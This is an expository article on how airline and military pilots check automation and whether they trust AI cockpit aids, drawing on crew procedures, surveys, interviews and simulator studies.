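# Pilot Trust in AI Teammates and the Checking of AI Calculations in Aircraft

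## How pilots check machines and each other today

Pilots have worked for decades with machines that calculate, advise and steer. On a normal airline flight, the autopilot flies most of the way and a flight management computer calculates the route, speeds and fuel. Newer aids use artificial intelligence (AI) to turn a controller's speech into text, pick out other aircraft in a camera image, or answer questions about the aircraft's manuals. Several developers and researchers call such a system an AI teammate because it shares tasks and exchanges information with the pilot, but others dispute the term. The pilot is responsible for the flight whatever the system advises, and many pilots say they would want to check an AI system's answer before acting on it.

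Checking here means comparing an output with something else the pilot knows, sees or can work out. Airline crews already check their instruments and each other this way all day, and any AI system in the cockpit has to fit into that routine.

### Two pilots, two roles

An airliner normally has a captain and a first officer. The captain is the pilot in command and, under the law of the United States and most other countries, has final authority over the aircraft and direct responsibility for it. At any given moment, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the flight path, and the other is the pilot monitoring, who watches, cross-checks and speaks up. The two usually swap these jobs from one flight to the next, but the captain remains in command while monitoring.

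The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017) is voluntary guidance for airlines. It recommends that the pilot flying stay engaged in flying even when the autopilot is on, and hand over to the other pilot before doing anything distracting. The monitoring pilot was called the "pilot not flying" until an earlier edition, *AC 120-71A* (2003), dropped the term because accident data and studies of crews had shown how important that pilot's monitoring was.

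Pilots follow a script when they speak up about a deviation. If the aircraft drifts above the glide path during the approach, for example, the monitoring pilot calls "one dot high", referring to the dots on the instrument that shows the deviation. The pilot flying answers "correcting" and does so. If the pilot flying doesn't respond to two such calls, the airline's procedure may require the monitoring pilot to take the controls and abandon the approach.

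Checklists work in a similar way. One pilot reads out an item, and the reply gives the actual state of the switch or instrument. The FAA discourages replies such as "set" or "checked" because a pilot can say them without looking. It wants both pilots to verify critical items, such as the flap setting and the data in the navigation computer.

### One altitude change

When a controller tells an airliner cruising on autopilot at 33,000 feet to climb to 35,000, both pilots hear the instruction over the radio. The pilot monitoring reads it back, and the controller listens for any difference. The pilot flying then sets 35,000 feet on the autopilot's control panel. In a check airlines call double-pointing, the pilot flying points at the number, and the pilot monitoring compares it with the controller's instruction, points at it too and says it aloud.

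After a pilot enters 35,000 feet in the altitude window, the autopilot on many types keeps holding 33,000 feet until a pilot selects a climb mode. The pilot flying selects one, and both pilots look at the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short labels on the main flight display that shows which modes are steering the aircraft now and which are armed to take over later. The FAA advises pilots to look at this strip after every change they make on the panel. Some airlines use the formula "Verbalize, Verify, and Monitor", which means that pilots say the new mode, confirm it, and watch what the aircraft does. The nose rises, the thrust increases, and the pilot monitoring calls out when 1,000 feet remain. Near 35,000 feet the label changes as the autopilot begins to level off. A pilot reads the change aloud, and both see the altimeter settle at the new altitude.

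Each comparison catches a different error. The read-back catches a misheard number, and the pointing catches a knob turned too far. A glance at the annunciator catches the wrong mode, and the altimeter catches an autopilot that is not doing what its displayed mode indicates. A check is stronger when it is independent, meaning that it does not share the inputs or method of the thing it checks. A second pilot who reads the same window as the first relies on the same input. The altimeter is better evidence, especially the one on the other pilot's side, which usually draws on separate sensors. None of these checks would reveal that the controller had chosen the wrong altitude.

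The FAA considers a pilot to be monitoring effectively only if he or she accepts that the displays may be wrong and keeps looking for other evidence. For example, pilots can compare the aircraft's pitch and power, whose normal values they know by heart, with how it is actually flying.

People are not especially good at monitoring. The same circular says it is hard when errors are rare, that it lapses in quiet periods as well as busy ones, and that pilots are often unaware that theirs has slipped. Procedures can make it harder. One airline required an announcement to passengers as the aircraft passed 10,000 feet, when the crew was likely to receive new altitudes and radio frequencies. The announcement occupied one pilot when both were needed, and the airline dropped the rule once it noticed the problem.

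### Fixed rules, learned behaviour and language

The autopilot in that climb is ordinary automation. Engineers wrote down its rules, tested it against them and listed its limits in a manual. A pilot who knows the mode, the target and the state of the aircraft can in principle predict what the autopilot will do next and explain why, and the FAA wants training to test this ability. But the pilot has to remember all the rules and notice which ones apply, and in practice pilots still make mistakes. The FAA singles out mode confusion, where the crew misunderstands what the autopilot is doing, as a vulnerability that appears in accident, incident and routine flight data.

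In machine learning, engineers choose a mathematical structure and adjust its parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and usually nobody can work out afterwards what they are. The finished system may still give the same output every time for the same input, but engineers lack an advance statement of which inputs it will get wrong. Mykel Kochenderfer, who studies autonomous systems at Stanford University, says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* (2026) that existing cockpit automation works within a narrowly defined scope, while the newer systems aim to handle a broader range of unexpected situations. That breadth makes the newer systems attractive, but it also means a pilot cannot learn them from a table of modes.

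A pilot using speech recognition can know its overall error rate but not which words it will get wrong. AVweb's *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* reports that researchers at Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, found that conventional transcription models got about 80 per cent of words wrong on aviation radio. After they modified an existing model for the purpose, the rate fell below 15 per cent. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how closely the training examples resemble the job. At a 15 per cent error rate, if errors were independent, only about 38 per cent of six-word instructions such as "Climb flight level three five zero" would be transcribed correctly (0.85 to the sixth power). Real errors cluster in bad transmissions, so the true share is higher, but a pilot would still want to hear the controller.

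A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text to predict what comes next, one fragment at a time. Most versions choose partly at random among likely continuations, so the same question can produce different wording and sometimes a different answer. A small change in the question can have the same effect. An autopilot has a few dozen mode labels, whereas a language-model assistant can produce any sentence, including one that is fluent but false. Giving the model the aircraft's manuals to search narrows the range, but it can still retrieve the wrong page or misstate what a page says. The pilot can predict little more than the general subject of a reply and has to judge each answer as it comes.

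### Cockpit AI in late 2026

Most of the tools pilots can use now run on a tablet and leave the flying to them. In July 2026 Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes a widely used flight-planning app, began offering plain-language summaries of NOTAMs, the coded notices that warn of closed runways and similar hazards. The app keeps the original notices, according to AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations*, so a pilot can compare the two. The company is also working with Archer Aviation on live transcription of controllers' speech. That project is at an early stage and uses recorded radio traffic, and AVweb notes that the partners have released no accuracy figures. Tablet apps were advising pilots before the current wave of AI. More than 40,000 pilots have used the weather app eWAS, from the aviation technology company SITA. Case's *New cockpit app helps pilots dodge turbulence*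 describes a successor that shows fuel-saving suggestions beside the forecast weather so that the pilot can judge whether they suit the conditions.

Systems that fly the aircraft remain experimental. The Boston company Merlin has fitted its Merlin Pilot to a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined utility aircraft, and claims hundreds of autonomous flights. Walsh (2026) reported in *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* that one landed at the Oshkosh air show on 17 July. The system interprets a controller's spoken instruction, replies by radio and converts the altitude, heading or speed into a command. The two pilots in the climb described above shared most of this same work between them. On the flight that CNN joined, a test pilot sat with his hands off the controls and said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned. New Zealand's regulator, working with the FAA, finished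 its third software review of the flight-control and speech components in August. Ryan (2026) adds in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* that the company and regulator have agreed what evidence the language processing will need, and that final certification is still to come. A version for the C-130J military transport is not yet on the aircraft, according to AVweb's *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program*. AVweb's *Merlin To Test Autonomous Caravan for Military Casualty Evacuations* reports that a Caravan flight in Morocco, with simulated casualties aboard and nobody at the controls, is planned for early in the US fiscal year 2027. Air forces are also developing uncrewed combat aircraft that a pilot in another aircraft would direct.

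### Trust and reliance

Engineers and psychologists who study such systems mostly take their vocabulary from Lee and See's 2004 review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a system will help achieve a goal in an uncertain and risky situation. It distinguishes this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. A pilot relies on a system by acting on its output or leaving a task to it.

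Pilots often use the systems they trust, but other things also affect use. A captain may trust a route-planning aid but ignore it during a busy descent because typing the request takes too long. Another may distrust a transcription but act on it anyway, having missed the radio call. Asking pilots whether they trust a system is therefore not enough to predict how they will use it. Lee and See's review includes a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), which measured people's general tendency to be complacent about automation and then had them watch for its failures. Where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4 per cent of the failures and those with low scores caught 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

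They also cite a comparison by Riley (1996) in which pilots trusted and relied on automation more than students did. They attribute the difference to familiarity. The comparison is evidence against the idea that pilots distrust machines in general, but it does not show how pilots regard AI, which few of them have used in flight.

A pilot's trust in a system should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Overtrust leads to misuse, and distrust leads to disuse, where people reject help that would have served them. Trust should also vary as performance varies. If a transcriber is right 95 per cent of the time on a clear channel and 70 per cent through static, a pilot who trusts it about equally in both cases has what Lee and See call poor resolution. Good trust is also specific to the function, so a pilot may rely on a system to hold altitude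 and still doubt its speech recognition.

Automation bias is a failure of reliance that takes two forms. A pilot may act on a wrong automated cue, such as by descending to an altitude that an automated transcriber got wrong. A pilot may also miss an event because the automation did not report it, as when the aircraft climbs through its assigned altitude and no alert sounds.

Calibration alone does not guarantee that a pilot and a machine perform well together. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, cites experiments in which calibration did not improve joint performance. One explanation it quotes is that the person and the machine may succeed and fail on the same cases. A pilot who correctly senses that the transcriber may be getting a garbled call wrong gains little if the pilot can't make out the call either. In that case, the pilot should ask the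 controller to repeat it.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the system does and how reliably it has done it. For example, an autopilot may have levelled off at the selected altitude on every flight a captain can remember. Process covers how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. A pilot who knows that the autopilot starts to level off sooner in a fast climb will not be alarmed when the nose drops early. Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether the pilot is using it for that. A radar picture sent to a tablet may be several minutes old, so it is meant for planning a route around a line of storms, not for flying between two of them.

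These bases for trust support one another, since a pilot who understands a system's method can estimate how it will perform in new conditions. In Lee and See's reading of the research, trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. Machine learning most weakens trust based on process, because even the people who built the system find its method hard to explain. Pilots then rely more on the system's record, which is less safe because, as the National Academies committee warns, past performance is a poor guide when situations have drifted away from those in the training data.

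The same committee says that people can also come to distrust an AI system when its advice is sound but looks wrong because it draws on information they do not have. For example, the system may suggest a turn away from clear sky because of a turbulence forecast that the pilot has not seen. If the screen shows the forecast beside the suggestion, the pilot can compare the two.

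## Finding out what pilots distrust and want to check

Most of what researchers know about pilots' attitudes to AI comes from long interviews with a few pilots or online questionnaires with one or two hundred respondents. Most pilots in these studies welcome AI's help with some tasks, which does not support the claim that pilots distrust it by default. Their objections are more specific, and checking the system's answers would settle only some of them.

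### What pilots raise in interviews

Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, interviewed four experienced pilots by phone or video call for about 90 minutes each. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and two of those also regularly tested passenger aircraft. The fourth had flown for an airline. All were men, and they averaged 55 years of age and 9,230 flying hours. The questions covered how crew members work together, the automation the pilots had used and their views on AI. The researchers transcribed the recordings, labelled passages by topic and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic analysis.

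All four pilots were open in principle to AI that could help diagnose a fault. Their main reservation was that today's systems are not intelligent enough to adapt when a flight departs from its plan. One had tried a research prototype and said he would have thrown a human co-pilot off the flight deck for behaving that way. They also described what researchers call clumsy automation, which reduces work in quiet periods but adds to it in busy ones. For example, a system set up for one mission may keep raising alerts after the mission has changed, and the pilot has to dismiss them. Another worry was loss of authority. One pilot recalled engineers who wanted to prevent an aircraft from entering a forbidden area. He told them the system should only alert the pilot, because the mission might lie inside the area.

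The pilots brought up trustworthiness less often. When they did, they mostly wanted reasons for advice that differed from what they expected. If a system proposes an airport that the captain has already ruled out, its reasons may show that it has a newer weather report or that it has missed a closed runway. One pilot pointed out that a captain can learn what to expect from a young co-pilot by talking to them, and asked about an AI system, "How does it tell how good it is?"

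This ranking counts against default distrust, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues inferred a topic's importance from how often it came up, and an interview that covers human crews at length may well prompt talk of human flexibility. A pilot could mention workload ten times and trust once, yet refuse to fly with a system he did not trust. The categories also overlap. Lee and See treat performance as one of the bases of trust, so a complaint that a system can't cope with a changed plan is partly a complaint about trustworthiness.

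Pilots also described in the interviews how they check things now. One said he looks at whether the hydraulic pressure is in the green band, and it doesn't matter to him whether it is 260 or 280 bar. Another said that every step in a checklist should produce an expected response, which the pilot looks for before going on. Both methods require the pilot to know beforehand what a good result looks like, but with a machine-learning system the pilot may not know this. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend helping pilots form an expectation before the system gives its answer, and explaining answers that surprise them. The first recommendation is close to what later work calls forward support.

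Researchers at the University of Melbourne asked pilots about a narrower product, a voice assistant for the cockpit. *What do pilots think of having more AI in the cockpit?* (Sear, Mattioli and colleagues, 2021) describes a continuing project to interview dozens of pilots. Many already used voice assistants at home, and some had built their own gadgets to open a garage door or turn on the heating. In the cockpit, they wanted an assistant that would monitor the weather from several sources and bring separate systems into one place. They also asked how they could verify or remember what it told them. This is harder with speech than with a screen, because a pilot can't look back at a spoken runway length. *Understanding the Utility of Digital Flight Assistants* (Gosper, Trippas and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper by members of the same team, describes its analysis as preliminary in the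 subtitle.

Military pilots have more experience of automation that changed while they were using it. *Lessons Learned from Aviators to Support Advanced Teaming and Training* (Scheff, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews of about half an hour each with over two dozen US Navy and Marine pilots of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Most had more than 1,000 flying hours. The paper starts from the premise that distrust of automation is widespread, but it describes the attitude found in the interviews more mildly, as "skeptical optimism". The pilots particularly wanted help with landing in dust or on a ship in turbulent wind, which they know stretches their skills. All wanted a person involved in critical decisions such as engaging a target, though some who flew newer and more reliable aircraft would also accept supervising a system that acted by itself.

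### A parent and a growing machine

*The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (Lopez, Textor and colleagues, 2023) reports on 14 interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after an unethical act. Once they regarded the machine as mature, they would probably lose trust in it after the same act.

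To trust the machine again, the pilots would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they doubted that they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve. Such a message is easy to produce and proves little. Stronger evidence would come from running the corrected version on the case that went wrong and on similar cases the developers had not used to correct it. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, a simulated teammate committed ethical violations and then apologised for them or denied them. Neither response repaired the participants' trust, although they still thought the teammate could be trusted with tasks. Both studies concern ethical violations, and pilots may well react differently to a wrong fuel figure.

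In the parental picture, the AI is a single being with a character. The four pilots in the German study also talked about it that way, and the literature often uses similar language. *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) in the flight deck* (Korentsides, Merwin and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents the subject as teamwork. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers should look beyond agents that imitate human skills, since a machine co-pilot would have to handle all the complications of flying before it was much help. A tool that does one calculation has less to handle, and a pilot can form a definite opinion of how well it does that calculation.

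### How common distrust is

The largest recent survey of pilots on this subject found more trust than distrust. For *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. Airline captains made up 41 per cent, first officers 34 per cent and flight instructors 12 per cent. Women made up 17 per cent of the pilots surveyed. The pilots answered on a five-point scale, which the table below reduces to three groups. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

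| What the pilots rated | Favourable or important (%) | Neutral (%) | Unfavourable or unimportant (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust in AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Confidence that AI can make accurate and timely decisions | 35 | 39 | 27 |
| Confidence in the safety and reliability of AI | 33 | 39 | 29 |
| Trust in AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot's intervention | 25 | 39 | 36 |
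| Trust in an AI decision as much as a human one | 17 | 36 | 47 |
| Importance of understanding how AI decides | 79 | 15 | 6 |
| Importance of being able to override AI and stay informed | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Pilots' trust falls steeply as AI takes over more of the decision. About half trust it to assist them, a quarter trust it to prevent a mistake on its own, and a sixth trust its decisions as much as a person's. Many pilots gave neutral answers, which is unsurprising given that the questions do not name a specific system.

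Miller and colleagues give higher figures for several of these items in their discussion. They report that 73 per cent of pilots believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but this includes the 39 per cent who were neutral. They also report that up to 40 per cent have difficulty telling AI from automation, this time counting neutral answers as difficulty. On that item, 61 per cent saw a clear distinction, 13 per cent did not and 26 per cent were neutral.

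The survey's introduction may also have raised the trust that pilots reported. It gave a ground proximity warning system as an example of simple AI that crews already use. That system compares the aircraft's position and path with the terrain and warns the crew of a possible collision. It has a long safety record, and many engineers would call it ordinary automation. A pilot thinking of that system could easily report more trust than one thinking of a chatbot.

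The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed aviation professionals more broadly in 2024 and 2025. In EASA's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance across eight imagined uses of AI, and the average was 4.4 on a scale of 7, slightly above the middle. Two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight, which could happen even if 87 per cent of respondents accepted each use, provided the refusals were independent of one another (0.87 to the eighth power is about a third, the share who would accept all eight). A person who rejects one use out of eight is judging that particular use, and the average does not suggest general hostility to AI.

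### What the pilots' associations ask for

The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) turned such concerns into a list of demands in December 2025. According to their *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a system should offer the pilot options, never a fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its level of confidence in each. The pilot should then choose one or none, and start any action that follows. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that receives input from an AI system.

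Suppose the weather closes an airliner's destination and the crew asks for help. A system that met these demands might list three airports with the fuel that would remain on arrival at each, the runway length, the latest weather and a confidence figure. The crew could check this information against the fuel gauges and what a controller tells them. If the system only loaded a route to one airport, the crew would have to work out afterwards why it had chosen that airport.

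Options and reasons may not reveal a mistake in the data behind them. If someone entered the wrong aircraft weight, all three fuel figures will be wrong, and the reasons for each will rest on the same mistake. An independent check has to start from another source, such as the fuel actually burnt since take-off. When the system marks its answers as 90 per cent certain, about nine in ten of them should be right, and someone has to have tested this on similar cases. Offering options also suits decisions that take minutes better than those that take seconds. An airliner's collision-avoidance system gives a single instruction, such as to climb, because there is no time to choose from a list.

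ECA and IFALPA object to regulators' efforts to build "trust" in AI, which they see as a kind of branding. In their view, trust should come from transparency, certification, understanding and training, and professionals should challenge an AI system's outputs where necessary. Like the researchers, they want trust to be calibrated. They also represent pilots' interests, including payment for the use of flight data in developing AI, which is a reason to examine each of their arguments separately. Their argument against advertising trust is strong, because a campaign can change how pilots feel about a system without changing how well it works.

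### Responsibility without control

Pilots answer for the outcome of a flight, so they resist systems that could decide it without them. One of the four German interviewees wanted to be involved before his aircraft did anything automatically. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority* calls the airline pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport and defends the pilot's role as an independent decision-maker. The joint position also warns that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision and nobody knows who is liable, the pilot may choose whatever is easiest to defend later. For example, a captain might follow a poor diversion suggestion because ignoring it would look bad at an inquiry.

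Checking the answer doesn't remove this objection, because a correct calculation can still come from a system that the pilot has no power to refuse. Pilots can check their control over the system by disconnecting it in a simulator or on the ground and confirming that it disengages, much as pilots of many light aircraft test the autopilot disconnect before take-off. On liability, ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct reliably what the system showed a person at any given time. Such a record would let a captain show that the advice was wrong or arrived too late.

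An override is hard to use if the pilot can't tell when the system has gone wrong. This may be why nearly all respondents agreed with the survey's question about overriding AI, which also mentioned staying informed. Because the question combined the two, the responses don't separate support for one from support for the other.

### Unknown competence

A captain learns what a new first officer can do by talking with them, watching them and knowing what their training required. The first officer can also say, "I haven't landed here before." An AI system may word its answer just as confidently when its training didn't cover the case. ECA and IFALPA point out that a system may present made-up answers without any sign that it is outside its design limits.

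Checking addresses this reason for distrust best. For instance, a pilot can compare a calculated landing distance with the aircraft's printed tables. Each comparison tests one calculation, and over time the comparisons build up a record of how often the calculations match the tables.

However, a single pilot builds up a record of the AI's answers slowly. After 50 correct answers in a row, the pilot can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only error rates above about 6 per cent. Even that assumes the next case resembles the first 50, and pilots worry about the unusual cases. Manufacturers and airlines can gather far more cases and publish the results by task and condition, such as dry and contaminated runways. Pilots need those results to know which tasks and conditions call for closer checking, but they still have to check a particular answer to know whether it is right.

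How much a pilot needs to know about a system is still an open question. The German Aerospace Centre ran a simulator study with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025, partly to answer it. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, each pilot went through three flight situations with an AI assistant and the same three without it. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions and asked them afterwards about their trust.

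### Automation that failed under pressure

Eleven of the Navy and Marine pilots had used early automation, and all 11 said the experience had affected their trust. The systems were unreliable at times, did things the pilots did not expect and tended to give no explanation. Some pilots reacted by taking back control quickly. One said that crews often disable equipment that gives many false alarms in a particular environment. Scheff and colleagues found that pilots could regain trust through practice and through newer, more predictable systems. In some cases, the pilots learned that the equipment had surprised them because they had misunderstood it.

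The best-known recent failure of this kind involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing equipped the aircraft with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and most pilots learned of it only after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. One of that aircraft's two sensors for measuring the nose's angle to the airflow wrongly indicated that the nose was much too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down while the crew trimmed it back up. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the type worldwide.

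MCAS was ordinary automation with fixed rules, but the pilots on the first flight could not have predicted how it would respond to a false reading because nobody had told them about it. Both crews were also close to the ground, with conflicting instrument readings and a stall warning shaking the control column. An alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

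Two sensors that measure the same thing should give similar readings, and software that moves the stabiliser should compare them before it acts. Boeing's original software lacked this check. The revised version includes it and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly for a single event. Once the nose is dropping, it is late for a pilot to begin this comparison, so the software should make it. Before accepting a new system, pilots can ask for a list of everything it can move and every input it uses, and try it in a simulator while an instructor fails those inputs one at a time.

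Clumsy automation needs a different test because its answers may be correct. An assistant that offers an accurate list of airports during an engine fire still interrupts the crew, and checking the list would take more of their time. Designers can test for clumsiness by measuring the crew's workload with and without the system in the busiest situations they can devise. The first guideline from Zhang and colleagues is that imperfect AI must not increase workload when a situation exceeds what the AI can handle.

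### Fear of replacement

Some pilots suspect that an assistant introduced to help two pilots will later be used to justify having only one. They have grounds for this, since the German simulator study was intended to show how far the assistant could support flying with a single pilot for part or all of a flight. *Airline Pilots in the Age of AI* (Harvey, 2026), a global study of pilots' work carried out with IFALPA's support, describes AI as an existential threat to airline pilots.

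But worry about jobs does not seem to explain most of the opposition. Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026), in *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*, surveyed 125 active, former and trainee pilots about two proposals. In the first, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests away from the cockpit. In the second, the aircraft has a single pilot for the whole flight. About 81 per cent rejected reduced crews overall. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for the first proposal and 1.59 for the second.

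Pilots who trusted automation more were somewhat more willing to accept smaller crews (a correlation of 0.32). The correlation between acceptance and job insecurity was −0.07, too small to distinguish from chance. With 125 respondents, the true figure could plausibly lie between about −0.25 and +0.10, so a weak link remains possible. The job insecurity scale was also the least consistent of those used, which tends to make correlations look weaker. Some pilots may also prefer to give safety as their reason when they are worried about their jobs too.

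Their stated reasons were mostly about safety, especially the loss of a second person to share the work and cross-check in an emergency. In the routine described earlier, the second pilot reads back, points and speaks up, and an AI system that took over this job would itself need someone to check it. When EASA concluded its study of reduced crews in June 2025, IFALPA treated the outcome as confirmation of pilots' safety concerns, in a statement carried in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

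Pilots can't learn what an airline intends to do with an AI system by checking the system's output. A written commitment on crew size would address the fear more directly. The Melbourne interviews revealed a related suspicion that the employer might see an assistant's conversation logs. The remedy is again an agreement, in this case about who may read the logs, but a pilot who doubts the agreement may stop talking to the assistant.

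### Asking pilots well

Interviewers learn more when they ask about a particular system and a particular flight. A pilot asked "Do you trust AI?" might think of a terrain warning or a science-fiction co-pilot. An interviewer can instead show the pilot a landing-distance calculation, explain what information the system had, and ask what the pilot would do next. Useful follow-up questions are what the pilot would compare the calculation with, how long that would take, and what result would make the pilot reject it. Some examples should contain errors that the pilot isn't warned about, since people are likely to look harder at an answer they know is wrong.

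Interviewers should let pilots describe a bad experience before introducing words such as "trust" or "teammate", and should record which concerns pilots raised unprompted. They can separate the reasons for distrust by changing one condition at a time in their questions. For example, they might ask a pilot who objects to an assistant whether the objection would remain if the airline guaranteed two pilots, and then whether it would remain if the system had a published error rate.

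Pilots also need to know who is asking and who will see the answers. They may be guarded with an employer and polite to a developer. Researchers have interests too. Scheff and Phillips, the first two names on the Navy and Marine study, work for companies that develop pilot training technology, and the study ends by proposing a training system. The pilots' complaints about existing training may be justified, but a second group with no training product should analyse some of the same transcripts. The Navy and Marine team also changed its questions as the interviews went on. This is a good way to discover new concerns, but it makes counts hard to interpret because later interviewees answered questions that earlier ones weren't asked.

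Small samples can show that a concern exists and explain the reasoning behind it, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. If a quarter of all pilots had some worry, a random sample of four would miss it about 32 per cent of the time, and a sample of 14 about 2 per cent of the time. Even if all four pilots in a random sample shared a concern, the proportion of all pilots who share it could be as low as about 47 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level. Because all four of their pilots shared the main concern, Zhang and colleagues were confident that a larger sample would have given similar results. They may be right, but a sample of three test pilots and a former airline pilot can't show it, particularly since test pilots spend their careers working with unfinished systems.

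Surveying more pilots does not correct for self-selection. In a random sample of 220 pilots, the figure of 52 per cent who trust AI to assist them would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The error can be much larger when pilots volunteer to take part. Suppose that 20 per cent of pilots distrust AI, and that they are three times as likely as the rest to answer a survey about it. They would make up 43 per cent of the replies, and collecting ten times as many replies in the same way would not change that. Researchers can reduce the problem by drawing names from an airline's full list, reporting how many pilots declined and following up with a few of those who did not reply.

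Pilots may also be wrong about themselves. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether monitoring automation was difficult, the pilots they interviewed reported no problems, and the question irritated some of them. One answered that this was what pilots were trained for. The researchers advised caution about that answer because of the large body of work on complacency and automation bias. Someone has to give pilots a wrong answer in a simulator to see whether they check it as they promised.

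## Measuring trust by what pilots do

In simulator tests, students and pilots have followed automated advice that other instruments could have shown to be wrong. Some pilots instead refuse help before they know how good it is. Questionnaires have so far not reliably predicted either behavior.

### Six things to measure

Questionnaires measure different attitudes depending on when people fill them in. Before a test, researchers usually ask about technology in general to measure a person's propensity to trust. Afterwards, they ask about the system the person has just used. Some also collect ratings during the flight, for example with a five-point scale on a tablet in the cockpit.

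The other five measures record behaviour:

- **Acceptance of advice** is the share of recommendations that a pilot follows. Researchers need to count right and wrong recommendations separately.
- **Delegation** means that the pilot hands a task to the automation without any prompting.
- **Compliance with prompts** means that the pilot switches the automation on after it offers to help.
- **Time to take over** runs from the first visible sign of trouble until the pilot takes control.
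- **Eye movements** show when the pilot looks at the raw instruments, such as the airspeed indicator or the fuel gauge, which show the state of the aircraft without the automation's interpretation.

Each behaviour can have several causes. A pilot may take over quickly out of vigilance or impatience, and may glance at the fuel gauge without comparing it with the computer's figure.

A test team should not rely on the questionnaire alone, as the invented figures below show. Two pilots each receive 40 recommendations about where to divert, of which 30 are right and 10 wrong.

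| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stated trust in the system (1 to 7) | 2 | 6 |
| Right advice accepted | 28 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| All advice accepted | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Correct decisions | 30 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Pilot A reports distrusting the system but accepts most of its mistakes, and would have made just as many correct decisions by accepting everything. Pilot B reports high trust but catches most of the mistakes. A might be too busy to check, or might dislike AI in general but still find each answer plausible. Counting how much advice each pilot accepted would also mislead the team, because the count doesn't show which advice the pilot rejected.

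### Stated trust and actual use

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared what aviators said about automation with how much they used it. The study tested 17 Army aviators (16 of them men), who averaged 39 years of age and about 2,190 flying hours. Each worked at a computer with a joystick in one hand and a mouse in the other, doing four tasks at once: tracking a moving target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications.

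The aviators could switch on automation for any of these jobs at any time. If their performance on a job fell below a set level, an on-screen prompt suggested doing so. They completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation set to be 70 per cent accurate and two with it set to be 90 per cent accurate. Before the trials, they answered six questions about their propensity to trust, and after each trial they answered twelve about their trust in the automation.

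Aviators with a higher propensity to trust gave the automation higher ratings after using it, but neither score predicted how much they used it. The automation's accuracy made no clear difference to use either. Their use depended largely on the task. Out of 68 trials, the aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Workload ratings were higher when aviators followed a prompt, averaging 20.8, than when they did not, averaging 15.9.

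Using the automation improved the aviators' scores by about one point for every additional 10 per cent of the time they had it on, but it did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators kept watching the automation after handing a job over to it. The team recorded eye movements, which could test this explanation, but left them out of the analysis.

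Delegation had a stronger effect on continued reliance than compliance with a prompt did. In the statistical models, the coefficient for how long the automation stayed on was 0.309 for delegation and 0.193 for compliance. Ranes and colleagues conclude that pilots rely on automation for longer when they choose it themselves, and that designers should preserve this choice.

The gap between the two coefficients is less certain than either one alone. If the estimates are independent, the difference of about 0.12 has a standard error of 0.07, and chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twelve. Timing could also explain the gap more simply, because an aviator can delegate a job at the start of a trial, but the prompt appears only after performance has dropped, when less of the five minutes remains.

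The lack of a measured link between trust and use also calls for caution, because a moderate link may exist. With 17 people, even a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation of nearly 0.5 in either direction. The study does show that a questionnaire can't replace watching a particular aviator do a particular job.

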